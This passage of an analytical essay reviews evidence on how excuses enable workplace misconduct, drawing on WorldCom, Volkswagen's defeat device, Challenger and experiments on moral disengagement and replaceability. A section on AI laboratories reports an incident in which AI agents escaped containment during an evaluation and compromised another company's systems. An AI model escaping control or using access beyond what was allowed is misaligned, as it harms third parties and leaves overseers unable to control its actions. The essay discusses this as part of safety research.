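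Seven of the 14 interviewees used metaphors of war to describe ordinary working life. One said, "We have to kill to eat." Another called his people soldiers and said that complying with the rules did not win wars. Nine described employees who felt at the mercy of their market, and one said that a company that stayed out of corruption could announce its bankruptcy straight away. Six described managers who tied each employee's job to the survival of the firm. The war metaphor offers two justifications, that soldiers have little choice about fighting and that they owe loyalty to the people beside them. Campbell suggests that employees who see their work this way come to think of bribery as a way to survive rather than as an ethical question.

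Most of these interviewees gave their impressions of what other people thought. Campbell and Göritz also had no comparison group of honest companies, where sales teams may talk about battles and enemies just as much. An experiment in Campbell's thesis partly provides this comparison. She asked 563 people to play an employee of a fictional company, and used pictures and statements of values to present its culture as either corrupt or ethical. More of them chose corruption when the culture was corrupt. The experiment shows that culture can shift a choice, but it provides little evidence of how much it would do so in a real firm, because nobody in a role-play risks a job or a prison sentence.

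Psychologists have studied similar misconduct under the name unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning acts that violate ethical standards but are meant to benefit the employer. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) pooled 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 participants and found a correlation of about 0.275 between unethical leadership and this kind of misconduct. Squaring that figure gives about 0.076, so differences in leadership account for less than 8 percent of the variation in this misconduct between employees.

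The studies' results varied widely, and Harun and Taib estimated that 92 percent of the variation was more than chance. This is probably partly because the studies counted quite different leaders as unethical. Some of these leaders broke rules for the firm's benefit, which is what Ashforth and Anand had in mind, while others were abusive or authoritarian, or demanded perfection. One statistical test suggested that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but a second found no sign of missing studies. Most of the studies were surveys, in which a correlation can also arise because a boss and her staff are under the same pressure. I expect leaders to matter, and these results fit that, but they don't show how much a corrupt boss changes what an honest employee does.

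### Challenger and the people who saw nothing to excuse

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching because they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints could fail in the freezing weather. Managers overruled them. Their decision can look like a knowing gamble to keep to the schedule.

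The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that conclusion in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize her account in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had seen O-ring erosion on earlier flights and documented it openly. Each time a shuttle returned safely, NASA took the flight as confirmation that the risk was acceptable, which made the next approval easier. Under pressure from a slipping schedule, NASA gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe.

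Safe flights are some evidence of safety, but less than they seem. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. If every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38 percent (0.96^24). Challenger's last launch was also in colder weather than any before it, so the earlier flights were little guide to its risk.

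Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch followed procedure and sincerely believed it was safe. *Business as usual* (Anand, Ashforth and Joshi, 2004) describes a different pattern at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, where many otherwise upstanding employees knowingly cooperated in fraud. If Vaughan is right, the NASA managers saw no violation, so they needed no neutralization to make their decision feel acceptable, and taking away any excuses they had would not have stopped the launch.

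The Thiokol engineers did not share this belief on the evening before the launch, so Vaughan's description of sincere belief applies to the people who overruled them. The best evidence of their sincerity is the paperwork from before the disaster, since people who think they are hiding a violation don't usually document it for their colleagues.

### Telling the two processes apart

An engineer who says "that seal has never failed" may be excusing a check he knowingly skipped, or drawing an honest but mistaken conclusion. People can use the same words in either case, so it is more useful to look at whether they hide the practice from those who could stop it.

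Volkswagen's engineers and managers hid their violation. The company sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that cheated on emissions tests. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, engineers objected in late 2006, and a manager told them to continue and not to get caught. A similar argument the following year ended the same way, and the practice then seems to have become routine. Volkswagen later accepted the underlying statement of facts as true in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The instruction not to get caught is hard to reconcile with a belief that the software was allowed.

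Concealing a practice suggests guilt more strongly than being open about it suggests innocence. The Greek study drew on 58 interviews with managers who had observed corruption in the public sector, where it was an open secret. Many accepted it as part of daily life but still thought it should be eradicated. Tolerating corruption had become normal among these bystanders, even though they disapproved of it. Most said they had not taken part, which the researchers could not check. WorldCom's accountants were only partly open. They told their auditors about the shorter waiting periods, but head office booked $391 million of the $828 million release in a part of the ledger that few employees could see.

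How people respond when their method stops working can also help show whether they believed their justification. Someone who releases accruals because he thinks they are surplus should stop when the surplus runs out. WorldCom's finance chiefs instead switched to a different accounting trick, which suggests they cared about reaching the target rather than estimating the bills correctly. At Volkswagen, some cars broke down because they stayed in test mode on the road. Supervisors worked with the engineers to fix the fault and encouraged them to conceal the software further. The Challenger managers are harder to judge this way because, although they went ahead after a warning, they may have thought the engineers' case about the cold was too weak.

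### Are AI laboratories drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organizations building AI are prone to the same drift that Vaughan found at NASA. They take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure, illustrate them with three disasters, and look for each in AI laboratories.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping schedule before Challenger | Competition between laboratories, and between the United States and China |
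| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy: division of labor and hierarchy keep information from those who need it | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
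| Weakened outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the regulator | Laboratories write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

If they are right, a laboratory could complete every safety test it had promised and still drift toward an accident, without anyone feeling they needed an excuse. That would make the drift harder to notice than a violation people knew they were committing.

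Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 organizations doing dangerous work have all four mechanisms, and that the mechanisms have no effect on accidents. Someone who picked three disasters at random would still find all four mechanisms in every one about 73 percent of the time. To learn whether drift raises the risk, researchers would need to compare these organizations with similar ones that had no disaster.

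Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare. This suggests that drift is common. But catastrophes in those industries are rare, so if drift is common, only a small share of cases can end in one.

The three cases also differ in how well they fit Vaughan's account. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns, which sounds less like sincere belief than Challenger does. They also write that the four mechanisms "appeared singly" in the historical cases but appear together in AI. That may be a reason to worry more about AI, but it also means none of the three disasters is a precedent for all four acting at once.

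Barkett and colleagues' evidence from AI is suggestive at best. They point to safety researchers who resigned in protest, and to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. The escape shows that the containment failed, but not that OpenAI had seen earlier warnings and come to accept them, as NASA had with the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues concede that the resignations and the changes in companies' safety policies are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

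They propose to tell learning from drift by tracking how each laboratory revises its safety policies. A company that is learning should revise them after new information about safety, while one that is drifting should loosen them after competitive events. This is a sensible test, but learning can also loosen a rule, for example when a company finds that it had overestimated a danger. And rival laboratories release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release.

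An outsider could easily have misjudged why WorldCom shortened its waiting period. The original 24 months had suited the confusion after a large merger in 1998, so cutting the wait to 12 months in 2000 could have looked like a sensible update. Only someone who had seen the messages from head office would have known that managers there wanted more money released that quarter.

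## Do justifications come before violations, and do they cause them?

Betty Vinson, the WorldCom accountant who at first refused to make the $828 million adjustment, gave in after a promise that it would happen only once. The excuse may have helped to cause the adjustment if she told herself "it's only this once" before making it. But if she acted out of fear for her job and used the promise only to console herself afterward, she would have made the adjustment without it. Discrediting an excuse can prevent a violation only if the person needs the excuse beforehand.

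### Before the act or after it

Sykes and Matza accepted that people justify an offense afterwards, but held that a justification can also come first and make the offense possible. In 1964 Matza called the resulting state "drift", a temporary release from moral constraint in which an offense becomes one option among others. Someone in drift can still decide against the offense, so the theory is harder to test because it allows for many people who have a justification and never act on it.

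The criminologist Travis Hirschi replied in 1969 that the excuse follows the offense and eases the guilt. For example, a boy steals a bicycle, feels bad, and then decides that the owner could afford another one. In 1984 W. W. Minor proposed combining the two views. When the boy considers a second theft, he already has the excuse from the first, and it lowers the guilt he expects to feel. Dickinson and Jacques (2019), in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, write that Sykes and Matza's claim about first offenses has received little support, and that this led researchers toward a sequence like Minor's.

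In 2005, Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research and concluded that neutralization theory explains why people persist in crime, or give it up, better than why they start. They also asked how anyone could neutralize something they had not yet done. One answer is that people can imagine an act and how they would feel about it, and Bandura thought this anticipated guilt held them back. One of Cressey's embezzlers could have eased that guilt by thinking of the money as borrowed before taking it.

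Inside a firm, different people may also commit the first offense and the later ones. Suppose a manager pays a bribe, feels uneasy, and decides afterwards that every competitor pays too. When he explains this to a new saleswoman, she hears the excuse before she has bribed anyone. Hirschi could be right about the manager, and the excuse could still help cause the saleswoman's first violation. Hirschi's objection is therefore weaker for organizations than for people who offend alone.

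### What interviews leave open

Interviews with convicted offenders, such as Cressey's and Benson's, cannot show whether the justification came before the offense. A man who recalls thinking "I'm only borrowing it" may remember correctly, or he may have told the story so often that he now remembers the excuse as coming first. Repeated interviews like Cressey's help expose careless lies, but they help less when the man has come to believe his own story.

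Researchers can avoid the effects of a trial by talking to offenders who haven't been caught, or at least aren't in prison. Dickinson and Jacques interviewed 63 current or recent sellers of illegal drugs, 33 around St. Louis and 30 in the suburbs of Atlanta. Those who sold marijuana, LSD or mushrooms rarely felt guilty. "There ain't no guilt in it man," one said. Sellers used neutralizations anyway, partly to avoid thinking of themselves as drug dealers. In St. Louis, sellers of drugs such as heroin and methamphetamine did express guilt about the harm to their customers.

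So a person who offers an excuse may not have felt guilty in the first place. The criminologist Volkan Topalli found that some hardened street offenders even neutralize acts of mercy, which violate the code they live by. The interviewer's questions can also draw out excuses. Interviewers asked the Atlanta sellers, "Do you feel guilty about dealing drugs?", and someone who answers no will probably go on to explain why. All 63 had already started selling, so even honest answers about what they thought before their first sale would have relied on memory.

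### Following the same people over time

Longitudinal studies avoid this reliance on memory. Researchers ask people which excuses they accept and, some months or a year later, ask what they have done, but comparing the two answers can still mislead.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and 200 of them already pad their expense claims. Of these 200, 160 accept the excuse that the company owes them the money, as do 80 of the 800 honest employees. The next year, everyone behaves as before. Among the 240 employees who accepted the excuse, 67 percent pad their claims, compared with 5 percent of the other 760. The excuse seems to be a powerful cause of padding, even though it changed nobody's behavior. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare people who previously behaved the same way. In this firm, that comparison would show no difference, because all of the 200 continue padding and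 none of the 800 start.

In *Techniques of Neutralization: A Reconceptualization and Empirical Examination*, Minor (1981) surveyed 478 students twice about minor misbehavior, including fighting, marijuana use and being drunk and disorderly. The results generally supported neutralization theory, but accepting an excuse predicted later behavior more strongly among students who had already done the same thing, the opposite of what Minor expected. He later proposed that an excuse for one offense makes the next one easier, which would explain this result. It may also be that students who had tried something knew whether they enjoyed it, and those who did had a reason both to excuse it and to do it again.

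Dickinson and Jacques point to Robert Agnew's 1994 study as an exception to the weak evidence on first offenses. Agnew used the National Youth Survey, which followed a national sample of Americans who were 11 to 17 at the start, with 1,655 participants in the second wave and 1,626 a year later. Few approved of violence in general, but a large share accepted that it was justified in particular situations, mostly on the grounds that the victim deserved it. Accepting these justifications appeared to contribute to violence, both within a single year and from one year to the next. The effect was strongest among adolescents who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends.

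Sykes and Matza's theory predicts that excuses will matter more among adolescents who disapprove of violence, since someone with no objection to violence has nothing to neutralize. If excuses were only a sign of a violent character, we would expect them to matter at least as much among adolescents who saw nothing wrong with violence. Agnew's result is therefore more persuasive than a plain correlation would be. The finding about friends is harder to interpret, because friends may provide the occasion for a fight but may also supply both the excuse and the pressure to join in.

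Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, used data on 626 young people in New Hampshire to test whether attitudes affect behavior and whether behavior affects attitudes. They found some influence each way, but behavior affected attitudes much more than the reverse. This is good evidence for Hirschi's view that the violation comes first, but the study measured attitudes toward delinquency, which are broader than excuses. A student can believe that stealing is wrong and still think that stealing from a rich department store doesn't count. Similarly, Agnew's adolescents mostly disapproved of violence but often excused it.

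*Withstanding moral disengagement* applies this kind of analysis to work. In the study's model, an employee does something that harms the employer or colleagues, disengages morally, and so does it again until the misconduct is routine. The researchers tested their questionnaire on 359 people in Britain and 1,308 in Italy, and then tested this model over several waves of surveys. They were particularly interested in moral self-efficacy, roughly a person's confidence that they can examine and control their own conduct. Roberta Fida of Norwich Business School explained in *Bad behavior at work linked to low levels of self-regulation* that people with high moral self-efficacy are more likely to learn from a lapse, while for those with little of it, moral disengagement makes wrongdoing normal and lets them repeat it "with little anguish".

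Panels like these still can't rule out a cause that changes between surveys. A new boss might demand false invoices and also tell the staff that every firm sends them. The staff would then accept more excuses and send more false invoices, and a researcher who didn't know about the boss would attribute some of the boss's effect to the excuses. *Neutralization* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, concludes that neutralizations play an important role in decisions to offend, but lists whether they come before the behavior among the theory's open issues.

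### Managers, scenarios and surveys at work

Findings about teenagers who excuse fights may not apply to managers who excuse dangerous products. Researchers can't ask a company to sell a dangerous product as an experiment, so they use scenarios. In *Do Women and Men Differ in Their Neutralizations of Corporate Crime?*, Vieraitis, Piquero and colleagues (2012) asked MBA students whether they would promote or hold back the sale of Panalba, a drug that in the scenario was known to harm people. Men and women differed in their decisions and in some of the excuses they accepted, but excuses and decisions were related in much the same way for both.

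Students in such a study don't risk their jobs or harm patients. They may say they would withdraw the drug but keep selling it if they had a real sales target to meet, or they may choose to sell it because the choice has no real consequences. It is also uncertain whether the justification comes before the decision. Someone may decide to keep selling and then, within a minute, agree with whichever excuses make that decision look reasonable.

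Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, measured excuses and conduct separately. Their questionnaire had eight statements, one for each of Bandura's mechanisms, which people rated from 1 to 7. The average score measures a person's general tendency to disengage morally. They then compared these scores with later answers about conduct or with other people's ratings of it.

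| Who took part | Misconduct measured | Relationship with moral disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 272 undergraduates | Their own reports of cheating, lying and stealing | Correlation of 0.31 |
| 304 MBA students | Whether they would send a client a fraudulent fax at a supervisor's request | One more point on the scale multiplied the odds by 2.15 |
| 250 undergraduates | Whether they would blame a subordinate to save their own bonus | One more point multiplied the odds by 1.93 |
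| 141 employees | Ratings by a supervisor and a coworker | Correlations of 0.47 and 0.52 |

Of the MBA students, 18 percent said they would send the fax. If a student had an 18 percent chance of sending it, 2.15 times the odds would mean a chance of about 32 percent. Moore and colleagues describe a student with the higher odds as 115 percent more likely to send it, but that is the increase in the odds. The probability rises by a little under 80 percent, which is still a large difference for one point on a seven-point scale. The students were also about to start a class on ethics and corporate social responsibility, where few people would want to say they would commit fraud.

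The ratings by supervisors and coworkers are the strongest part of the study. When people report both their own excuses and their own misconduct, the more candid ones will admit to more of each, so the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Having someone else rate the misconduct largely removes this problem. These ratings also have weaknesses, because the employees sent the survey link to their own supervisor and coworker, who could report only what they had noticed.

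The one-month gap between the undergraduates' two surveys is weaker evidence than it seems that justifications came first. In the second survey, the students reported how often they had done 13 dishonest things, many of which they could have done before the first. Employees may likewise have broken rules for years and adopted their justifications along the way.

Moore and colleagues combined the four samples, totaling 857 people, and estimated an average correlation of 0.30 between the tendency to disengage and misconduct, or 0.36 after corrections. The uncorrected figure means that the tendency accounts for about 9 percent of the differences in misconduct between people, a fair amount for this kind of research. Among the first group of undergraduates, the scale still predicted misconduct after the researchers accounted for empathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others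 for one's own ends, so a ruthless personality alone does not explain the link. Moore and colleagues called for studies that measure later misconduct objectively in real workplaces.

### Guilt after the act

Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pooled workplace studies in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* and found more misconduct among employees who disengaged morally. They were also less likely to notice that a moral question was at stake, judged wrongdoing less severely, and expected to feel less guilt. These differences statistically helped to explain the misconduct. The results fit Bandura's claim that people disengage before they act.

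The same pattern could have other causes. Moral disengagement was also correlated with abusive supervision, a wish to leave the job and poor performance. An employee whose boss humiliates him may decide that the company deserves to be cheated, and may also falsify his expenses. If the boss's treatment caused both, talking the employee out of his excuse would leave him just as angry and perhaps just as dishonest.

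Ogunfowora and colleagues also found that employees who disengaged morally reported more guilt and shame after misconduct, although in theory their excuses should have relieved guilt. One explanation is that these employees had done more to feel guilty about. Another is that their excuses worked during the misconduct but wore off afterward.

*Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a person's general tendency to disengage morally and the excuses that person makes right after a particular act. In three studies, one of which measured cheating objectively, people with a stronger general tendency felt more guilt after misconduct. In a fourth study, those with a stronger tendency who made little or no excuse right after the act felt guilty and later emotionally exhausted, while those who did make excuses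 felt less guilt.

If this is right, Sykes and Matza described the excuse that gets a person to act, and Hirschi described the one the same person needs afterwards. Remorse would also be poor evidence that someone had no excuse at the time, because people can excuse an act beforehand and still underestimate the guilt they will feel.

### An experiment that made excuses harder

To find out whether excuses cause dishonesty, a researcher has to vary how easily people can find an excuse while keeping the temptation the same. The psychologist David Bersoff did this in an experiment published in 1999. He overpaid people for taking part in a study and watched whether they pointed out the mistake. According to Colgate University's *Why good people sometimes to bad things*, 80 percent kept the extra money when nothing made excuses harder to find.

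Bersoff used three methods to make it harder for other participants to justify keeping the money. He made some feel more responsible for the overpayment, so they could not easily call it someone else's mistake. He explicitly linked keeping the money to harm to a particular person, so it was harder to say that nobody would suffer. He had some participants criticize other people for excuses like the ones they might want to use. When he combined methods, only 17.5 percent kept the money.

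*Why good people sometimes do bad things* (Bersoff, 2001) reports 120 participants spread over several conditions, so each percentage is rough, but a fall of 62.5 points is far too large to be luck. If we assume that the obstacles never made anyone more likely to keep the money, then roughly 20 percent of people would have returned it with or without them, 17.5 percent would have kept it either way, and the remaining 62.5 percent would have decided differently depending on the obstacles.

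Bersoff's experiment leaves some doubt about whether keeping the money depended on the excuses. Learning that a particular person will suffer weakens the excuse, but it also gives people a new reason to be honest. Bersoff anticipated this objection and ran a follow-up study, which indicated that the obstacles had probably not worked by making it seem more unethical to keep the money. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can feel sorrier for an identified victim without judging the act to be any worse.

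Of the three obstacles, criticizing other people's excuses targets the excuse most directly, because it changes neither the sum nor the victim. The exercise could also have worked by making participants think about honesty in general or worry about looking like hypocrites. But the three obstacles had little in common except that each made a familiar excuse harder to use, and one explanation that covers them all is more convincing than a separate one for each.

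Bersoff also found that people's stated moral views did not predict whether they returned the money. Those who kept it were apparently no less likely to think that this sort of thing is wrong. This fits neutralization theory and is another reason to be cautious about scenario studies, which depend on what people say about right and wrong.

Other experiments have given participants an excuse instead of blocking one. In three of the studies in *Cheating more when the spoils are split* (2010), participants thought overstating their performance on a task was less unethical if the benefits were split. In the third study, this milder judgment helped explain why people overstated their performance more when they shared the gains. "It helps someone else too" resembles an appeal to higher loyalties, but it may also be a sincere motive, since a generous person might cheat for another's benefit without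 needing an excuse. The researchers also varied only whether the gains were shared, not how participants judged cheating, so participants who had already decided to cheat may have judged it more kindly as a result.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that excuses cause some small acts of dishonesty, even by people with no history of dishonesty, which contradicts the view that excuses only come afterwards. They are weaker evidence about fraud at work. Nobody in Bersoff's study risked losing a career by being honest, and the penalty for silence was probably small. Guilt was therefore almost the only thing stopping participants from keeping the money, and we should expect excuses to matter most in that situation.

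For an accountant who fears for her job, as many at WorldCom did, a better excuse may affect her feelings more than her actions. But corporate violations often go on for years, and the longitudinal studies suggest that excuses may do more to keep people breaking rules than to get them to start. Vinson's case fits either view. She took part for six more quarters after the promise that it would happen only once, so she must have found other excuses or been frightened enough to continue without them.

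## Does believing that others would do it anyway change behavior?

Vinson could also have told herself that refusing was pointless. When UUNET's acting finance chief refused to release $50 million, she made the entry instead, so his refusal didn't prevent it. An accountant who had watched this could reasonably think, "If I don't do it, someone else will." This replacement excuse depends on whether the person is pivotal, meaning their choice decides whether the harm happens. The argument is sometimes sound, but people may also act on it when it isn't. Economists have studied how it affects behavior by paying people to cause small harms and varying how easily someone else could cause them instead.

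### Groups in which one consent is enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered participants in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to let a healthy young mouse die. Participants first watched a video of gas killing four mice. A laboratory had bred the mice in the experiment for research but could not use them. Laboratories commonly kill such mice, so the experiment saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.

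Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices. Each could still take €10 or refuse it, but if anyone in the group took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took it, and no mice survived. If deciding in a group made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming.

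A second experiment greatly strengthens the case. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 percent of participants kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3 percent kept it and no group donated anything.

Suppose the death of the eight mice would trouble a participant as much as losing €30. If she were deciding alone, she would refuse €10. In a group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If she puts the chance of that at 50 percent, refusing spares her an expected €15 worth of guilt, so she still refuses. At 10 percent it spares her only €3, and she takes the money. In effect, she multiplies the guilt she would feel by the chance that her refusal decides the outcome.

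The participants' beliefs fit this reasoning. Right after choosing, they estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, and those who gave lower estimates were more likely to have taken the money. In the mouse experiment, the median estimate was about 10 percent, but the true chance, given how many people took the money, was about 0.2 percent, so most participants overestimated their influence. Falk and colleagues calculate that if everyone had known the true odds, almost nobody who reasoned this way would have refused. Some people don't reason this way, since in each experiment about 18 percent of those who thought they had no chance of changing the outcome still refused the money.

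Someone who has just taken the money has a motive to say that the mice were doomed. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict behavior in the charity experiment, and their average estimate was close to the participants' own. This is evidence against widespread self-deception, but selfish people may also expect others to be selfish, which would produce the same link between beliefs and choices. A surprise second round provides better evidence. After group members learned that somebody had destroyed the donation, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 points, compared with less than one point among people deciding alone. Members whose estimate of their own influence had fallen further were also more likely to keep the money in the second round.

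Groups differ from individuals in other ways too. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may not want to be the only one who goes home without €10. This could produce some of the effect even if nobody thought about being replaceable.

In another version of the charity experiment, the eight members chose one after another and knew what those before them had done. About 32 percent kept the money while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95 percent once somebody had destroyed it. Those who kept the money after that arguably did nothing wrong, because refusing could no longer help anyone.

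The people who went first could say only that somebody later would probably keep the money. In the first round, 43.3 percent of them kept it themselves, about the same as among people deciding alone. In the second round, after nearly all of the groups had lost their donation, 76.7 percent did. There were only 30 first movers, but the change is large. It suggests that the possibility of being replaced may not affect people much until they have seen it happen.

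### Markets with and without a replacement

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had already concluded in 2013 that market interaction lowers moral values. In their study, 46.0 percent of people deciding alone would let a mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 72.2 percent of people bargaining with a partner over €20. The first figure is 57 of 124 people, the same as in the later study of groups, so the two studies apparently share these participants.

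However, the market participants had bargained for ten rounds, while the others had chosen once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, a charity lost 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
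|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The percentages show how many people would accept 10 francs or less. Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but the market made no significant difference once the number of rounds was the same. Part of the effect of repetition arises because both studies used the lowest price a person accepted in any round, so someone who refused nine times and gave in once counted as giving in. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people also treated a generous choice in one round as a license for a selfish one in another, much like a ledger justification.

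This is a good reason to doubt Falk and Szech's conclusion, but it isn't evidence against the replacement excuse. In a market with one buyer and one seller, either can save the donation by refusing to trade, so neither can say that someone else would have made the deal.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, built markets in which traders could say that others would trade anyway. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth up to €3.80 to the buyer and seller combined. This gain shrank to €0.20 by the end of trading, while the loss to UNICEF stayed the same. Every trader faced the same terms at each point, so a more scrupulous trader gained no advantage by waiting.

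The three main markets differed in how much each person could trade.

| Market | Most that one trader could trade | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-unit | 1 of 5 units | 75.5% | 16% |
| Restricted multi-unit | 3 of 15 units | 78.3% | 32% |
| Unrestricted | All 15 units | 99% | 83% |

In the two restricted markets, a trader who held back reduced the total the market could trade. In the unrestricted market, someone else could make the trade instead, and 83 percent of traders tried to make even 20-cent trades. When people from this market decided individually, only 9 percent were willing to cancel a first donation for 20 cents.

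A few ruthless traders could also have produced the 99 percent, since nothing stopped them from making all the trades themselves. But 72 percent of the people who had placed an above-average value on the donations tried to make the last trades. Ziegler and colleagues also ran unrestricted markets only for people with middling concern for the charity, and these traders made 99.8 percent of the possible trades.

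Ziegler and colleagues then changed what participants believed about the other traders. Before a late trade, they showed some participants figures from an earlier market in which many people had tried to make that trade, and showed others figures from one in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 of the nine other traders to be active, and the second expected about 3.6. Among those whose turn it was to make the first offer, 70 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second tried to trade.

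This is the best evidence that the belief itself changes behavior, because the researchers assigned it at random. It is less clear which excuse the belief supported. A trader who learns that many others trade can conclude that refusing is useless (the replacement excuse) or that trading is acceptable because everyone does it (social weighting). Ziegler and colleagues also asked some participants to estimate the chance that the next trade depended on them. Their answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to trade, and did not predict their own trading as the replacement excuse would imply. The researchers suspect that the question was too hard to answer while trading, which is plausible because uninvolved observers answered it consistently.

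Social weighting alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the restricted and unrestricted multi-unit markets. Participants in the restricted market made over three-quarters of the possible trades, so everyone could see plenty of others trading, yet most people held back from the worst trades. I think the most likely explanation is that being replaceable led more people to trade, and seeing them trade then encouraged the rest.

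### Keeping a norm and breaking it

After the trading ended, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants to rate how socially appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation in exchange for €1. Participants earned a bonus if they gave the most common answer in their session. The average rating was around "somewhat socially inappropriate" in all three markets, with no significant difference between them. People in the unrestricted market apparently still recognized the norm, but most of them stopped obeying it.

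Participants earned the bonus by guessing what others would say, so the ratings measure a shared norm better than they measure anyone's own moral judgment. Participants also rated a trade that paid €1, although the last trades paid much less. Cancelling a donation for a few cents is harder to defend, so the gap between norm and behavior is probably larger than the ratings suggest. The result resembles what Sykes and Matza described among delinquents. It also means that a company can't safely assume that employees who condemn a practice in a survey would refuse to take part in it.

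Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from experiments outside a market. They tested whether people became more willing to act selfishly when another participant could take the selfish action if they did not. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, they concluded that people do not use the replacement excuse where a social norm classifies the selfish action as immoral, but do use it where no such norm exists. The published version is more cautious, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

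Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' study had a norm, but it hardly restrained them once they were replaceable, so having a norm can't be enough. Norms in such experiments vary in strength, and theirs may have been too weak. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 people how most others would judge taking 20 francs at the leprosy patient's expense, 61 chose "somewhat" or "very" inappropriate, and "very" was the most common answer. A norm that strong might have still restrained people in the unrestricted market, where the average rating was milder.

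Another explanation is that people follow a norm only while they think others do. Participants in the unrestricted market saw trade after trade go through over four rounds, which was constant evidence that others were ignoring the norm, and they had only 14 seconds to think about each decision. This explanation would also fit the first movers in Falk and colleagues' charity experiment, who became much more selfish after seeing the donation destroyed.

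The two studies may disagree less than they seem. An experiment that finds no effect of the excuse may have missed a small one, which would fit the more cautious 2023 wording. People in an unrestricted market with nine other traders also have better reason to think they are replaceable than people with only one possible replacement. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference paper on consumers, interprets the earlier non-market results as showing that the excuse depends strongly on both norms and people's beliefs about whether their own choice changes the outcome. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the strength of the norm and the visibility of other people's violations in the same market. I suspect visibility matters more, because it would also explain why behavior worsened between rounds in groups but not among individuals.

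### Changing only the words

In all of these experiments, being replaceable also changed what a refusal could achieve. So a participant who took the money may have been making an excuse, or may have correctly judged that refusing would do no good. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) kept the situation the same and changed only how they described it.

Their preliminary draft covers 2,369 people in Germany who chose between a cheaper product and a cleaner one. For instance, a flight from Munich to Paris cost €85 and emitted 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the train cost €110 and emitted 24 kilograms. The other choices were between T-shirts of ordinary and organic cotton, and between apples from New Zealand and from Germany. For a random fifth of participants, the researchers carried out one choice by paying the price difference in cash or funding a matching cut in emissions.

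One group read no extra text. A second read only neutral facts, for example that both kinds of ticket were still available and both journeys would take place. A third read the same facts and an excuse, "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead." A fourth read that the seat might otherwise stay empty, which Danzer and Holzmann call the waste excuse.

| Increase in cheaper, dirtier choices, compared with no text | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
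|---|---|---|
| Flight | 5.5 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary T-shirt | 5.4 points (marginally significant) | 11.5 points |
| New Zealand apples | No significant change | 7.9 points |

Overall, 35 percent of participants chose the flight, so 5.5 points is a modest but meaningful effect for one sentence. The excuse itself may have added slightly less. The neutral facts had no significant effect by themselves, but if they raised the share choosing the flight by two points, the excuse added only 3.5. By chance, the replacement group also had fewer Green voters and more supporters of the far-right AfD than the group without any text. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for this, but the imbalance is another reason to be cautious about a small effect.

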